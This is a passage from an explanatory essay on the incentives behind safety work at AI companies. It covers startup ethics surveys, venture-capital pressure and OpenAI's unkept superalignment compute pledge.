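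Writing down principles takes little effort, so the researchers also asked whether firms had given anything up because of them. Of the 93 firms with principles, 37 had turned down business, 33 had dropped training data and 10 had dismissed an employee because of their principles. Slightly more than half had done at least one of these. These actions are better evidence of commitment than the document, though a firm may have refused a client for several reasons and credited its principles afterwards.

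Only 6 percent of the companies approached replied to the survey, and founders with principles were probably more willing to answer questions about them. If none of the companies that did not reply had principles, the true share would be under 4 percent. The questions also concerned privacy and bias more than physical danger or loss of control. One of the survey's ethical actions is hiring a woman or a member of a minority as a programmer, which may be good but does not obviously prevent harm from a product.

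Outside pressure seemed to matter more than anything inside the startup. Firms that shared data with a large technology company were 23 percentage points more likely to have AI principles (with a margin of error ranging from about 7 to 39) and to have turned down business. Firms that had already dealt with the EU's privacy law were 24 points more likely to have principles and 18 points more likely to have dropped data. The large companies may have made their partners more careful, or may have chosen partners that were already careful.

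In the simplest comparison, startups that had raised a Series A or later round were about 25 percentage points less likely to have principles. But the paper's abstract lists such funding among the factors that made principles more likely, apparently because of a further test that combined it with how early the firm had raised money. Only a small minority of the firms had raised such a round, so the survey provides little evidence on whether investors discourage principles.

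A later and larger survey makes investors look better. In *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024), 59 percent of the 376 respondents had ethics principles. Having principles was not associated with more funding, but startups that had dropped data, turned down business or hired minority programmers tended to raise more venture capital afterwards. Investors may have learned to ignore stated principles and reward actions that require a sacrifice. Alternatively, the stronger startups may have been able to turn down clients and would have raised more money anyway.

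Respondents to both surveys were mainly founders and executives, who may know the principles better than the people who have to apply them. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025), a survey of 414 people who develop AI in 43 countries, found that familiarity with ethics principles and with ways of reducing risk varied by role and region. It did not single out startups, but a tester at a startup could have never read the principles that the chief executive reports having.

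### Investors in a hurry

For *The Hidden Cost of Venture Capital*, Aguirre (2025) spent more than five years studying six firms, including startups, venture funders and companies that bought startups, and conducted more than 150 interviews. She concludes that venture capital crowds out social goals, such as better nutrition for children, even when founders still believe in them and investors support them. Managers have limited attention, and after a venture round they focus on growing fast and preparing for a sale or listing, so a company can drop a social goal without anyone ordering it to.

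The hurry comes from how funds measure success. Aguirre estimates that a ten-year fund has to return about three times its money, or 12 percent a year, to justify the risk. If a startup sells two years later than planned, it has to sell for about a quarter more to give the same yearly return. If it sells six weeks late, it has to sell for only about 1.3 percent more, so the battery company could fix its switch at little cost to the fund. The short delay becomes expensive only if the company misses a funding round or a rival reaches the customers first.

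The same hurry affects how startups treat dangers that take years to appear. If the chance of disaster is 2 percent a year, there is about a 90 percent chance that nothing will have happened after five years, when the investors may be selling. A buyer who knew the risk would pay less, which gives the company a reason not to study it too closely before the sale.

Aguirre found the same pattern among "impact investors", who seek a social benefit as well as a profit. They tended to assume that the good a company's product did would grow with the company. In the firms she studied, financial and social goals conflicted, and the social goals needed separate expertise. Impact investors also kept the ten-year funds and the need for a big sale. Some have tied part of their pay to social results and forfeit money to charity if they miss their targets. A fund could do the same with safety if it found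 a measure that a company could not easily game.

Her opening example is less convincing as evidence about venture capital. Plum Organics, a baby food startup with strong social commitments, sold itself to Campbell Soup for $250 million in 2013. A few years later it dropped its certification as a socially responsible business, and Campbell sold it at a loss in 2021. The decline came after the venture investors had left, so Campbell may have been responsible.

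Aguirre acknowledges that a study of six firms can show how crowding out happens but not how often. Safety also differs from the goals she studied, because a company that stops donating baby food loses some goodwill, while one whose product injures people may lose its buyer. Investors who want to exit quickly are therefore likely to protect safety better than charity, at least against harms they expect to appear before they exit.

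### Twenty percent of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people, a problem it said it did not yet know how to solve. It called the work "superalignment" and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". According to a later *New Yorker* investigation, this computing power was potentially worth more than $1 billion.

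OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, and moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, had both just left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI divided up computing power every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between those decisions, but executives routinely refused the team's requests.

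Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, then lost his influence after Altman returned. After that, nobody on the team had enough standing to argue for its share. One source disagreed and said the problems had existed from the start. The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or equity.

*OpenAI #16*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes findings on the pledge from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's *New Yorker* investigation, which Semafor summarised in April in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it actually received 1 to 2 percent of the company's computing power, and one researcher said most of that was on the oldest chips. The team believed OpenAI was saving better hardware for work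 that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the promise had never been realistic. Even if that was true, her reply did not address how much computing power the problem needed.

The pledge was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until a large amount in the last year. If OpenAI had secured 1,000 units of computing power by July 2023, 20 percent would be 200 units, or 50 a year if spread evenly. If the company's yearly use then grew to 2,500 units, those 50 would be 2 percent of it. The 1 to 2 percent reported in the *New Yorker* may therefore be a share of a different total from the one in the pledge, and does not alone show that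 OpenAI broke its word. The accounts of refused requests are stronger evidence. The four years do not end until July 2027, but the team that was supposed to use the computing power no longer exists.

Leike called the promise "a pretty effective retention tool". If that is right, the promise benefited OpenAI whether or not the company kept it, because it gave researchers who worried about safety a reason to stay. Outsiders who counted the promise as safety investment in 2023 would have been badly misled.

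The figures in the 2026 investigation describe a team that OpenAI disbanded in 2024. They do not show how many safety staff the company has in late 2026 or what it spends on them, and they cannot be compared with Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's spending. A fair comparison would need each company's safety staff and computing power, counted in the same way, and the releases it delayed because of test results.

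### When safety sells

AI companies can reply that safety work pays for itself. When Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote of a "harmony of safety and capabilities" and said they wanted to test models closely while developing them. The claim has some merit, since a chatbot that follows instructions reliably is both safer and more useful than one that does not. Some of the founders Winecoff and Watkins interviewed made the same point about small companies. A tool that works equally well for all racial groups can sell to more customers, and one founder said customers found FDA approval more persuasive than statistics.

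Sales can change the decision in the $30 million example. If the precaution also brought in $25 million of business, its total benefit to the company would be $35 million, and the company would pay for it without any law or insurance. But founders who thought the danger was a tenth as high would expect a benefit of only $26 million, so they would still refuse.

The argument is weaker for precautions that customers never notice. Suppose a company can afford only one of two $30 million projects. The first makes its chatbot more polite, brings in $35 million and prevents $5 million of expected harm. The second brings in nothing and prevents $100 million of expected harm. The company will choose the first, and can truthfully report that it spent $30 million on safety. The superalignment team's work was like the second project, since it concerned systems that did not yet exist for anyone to buy.

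Altman and Brockman had a scientific reason for concentrating on current models. Researchers can test whether a precaution works on a model they have, but it is harder to know whether research on a hypothetical system is useful. Their preference could be sensible even if it also matched what sells.

When the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, they obtained 20 concessions. The most important, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), legally requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity, when they decide on safety and security. A director who followed that duty would count all $100 million of the harm prevented in the example, not just the company's $10 million. But the duty doesn't correct for optimism,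 so a director who thought the danger was a tenth as high would still count only $10 million and turn the precaution down. The duty also applies to directors, whereas by Kahn's account executives refused the superalignment team its chips.
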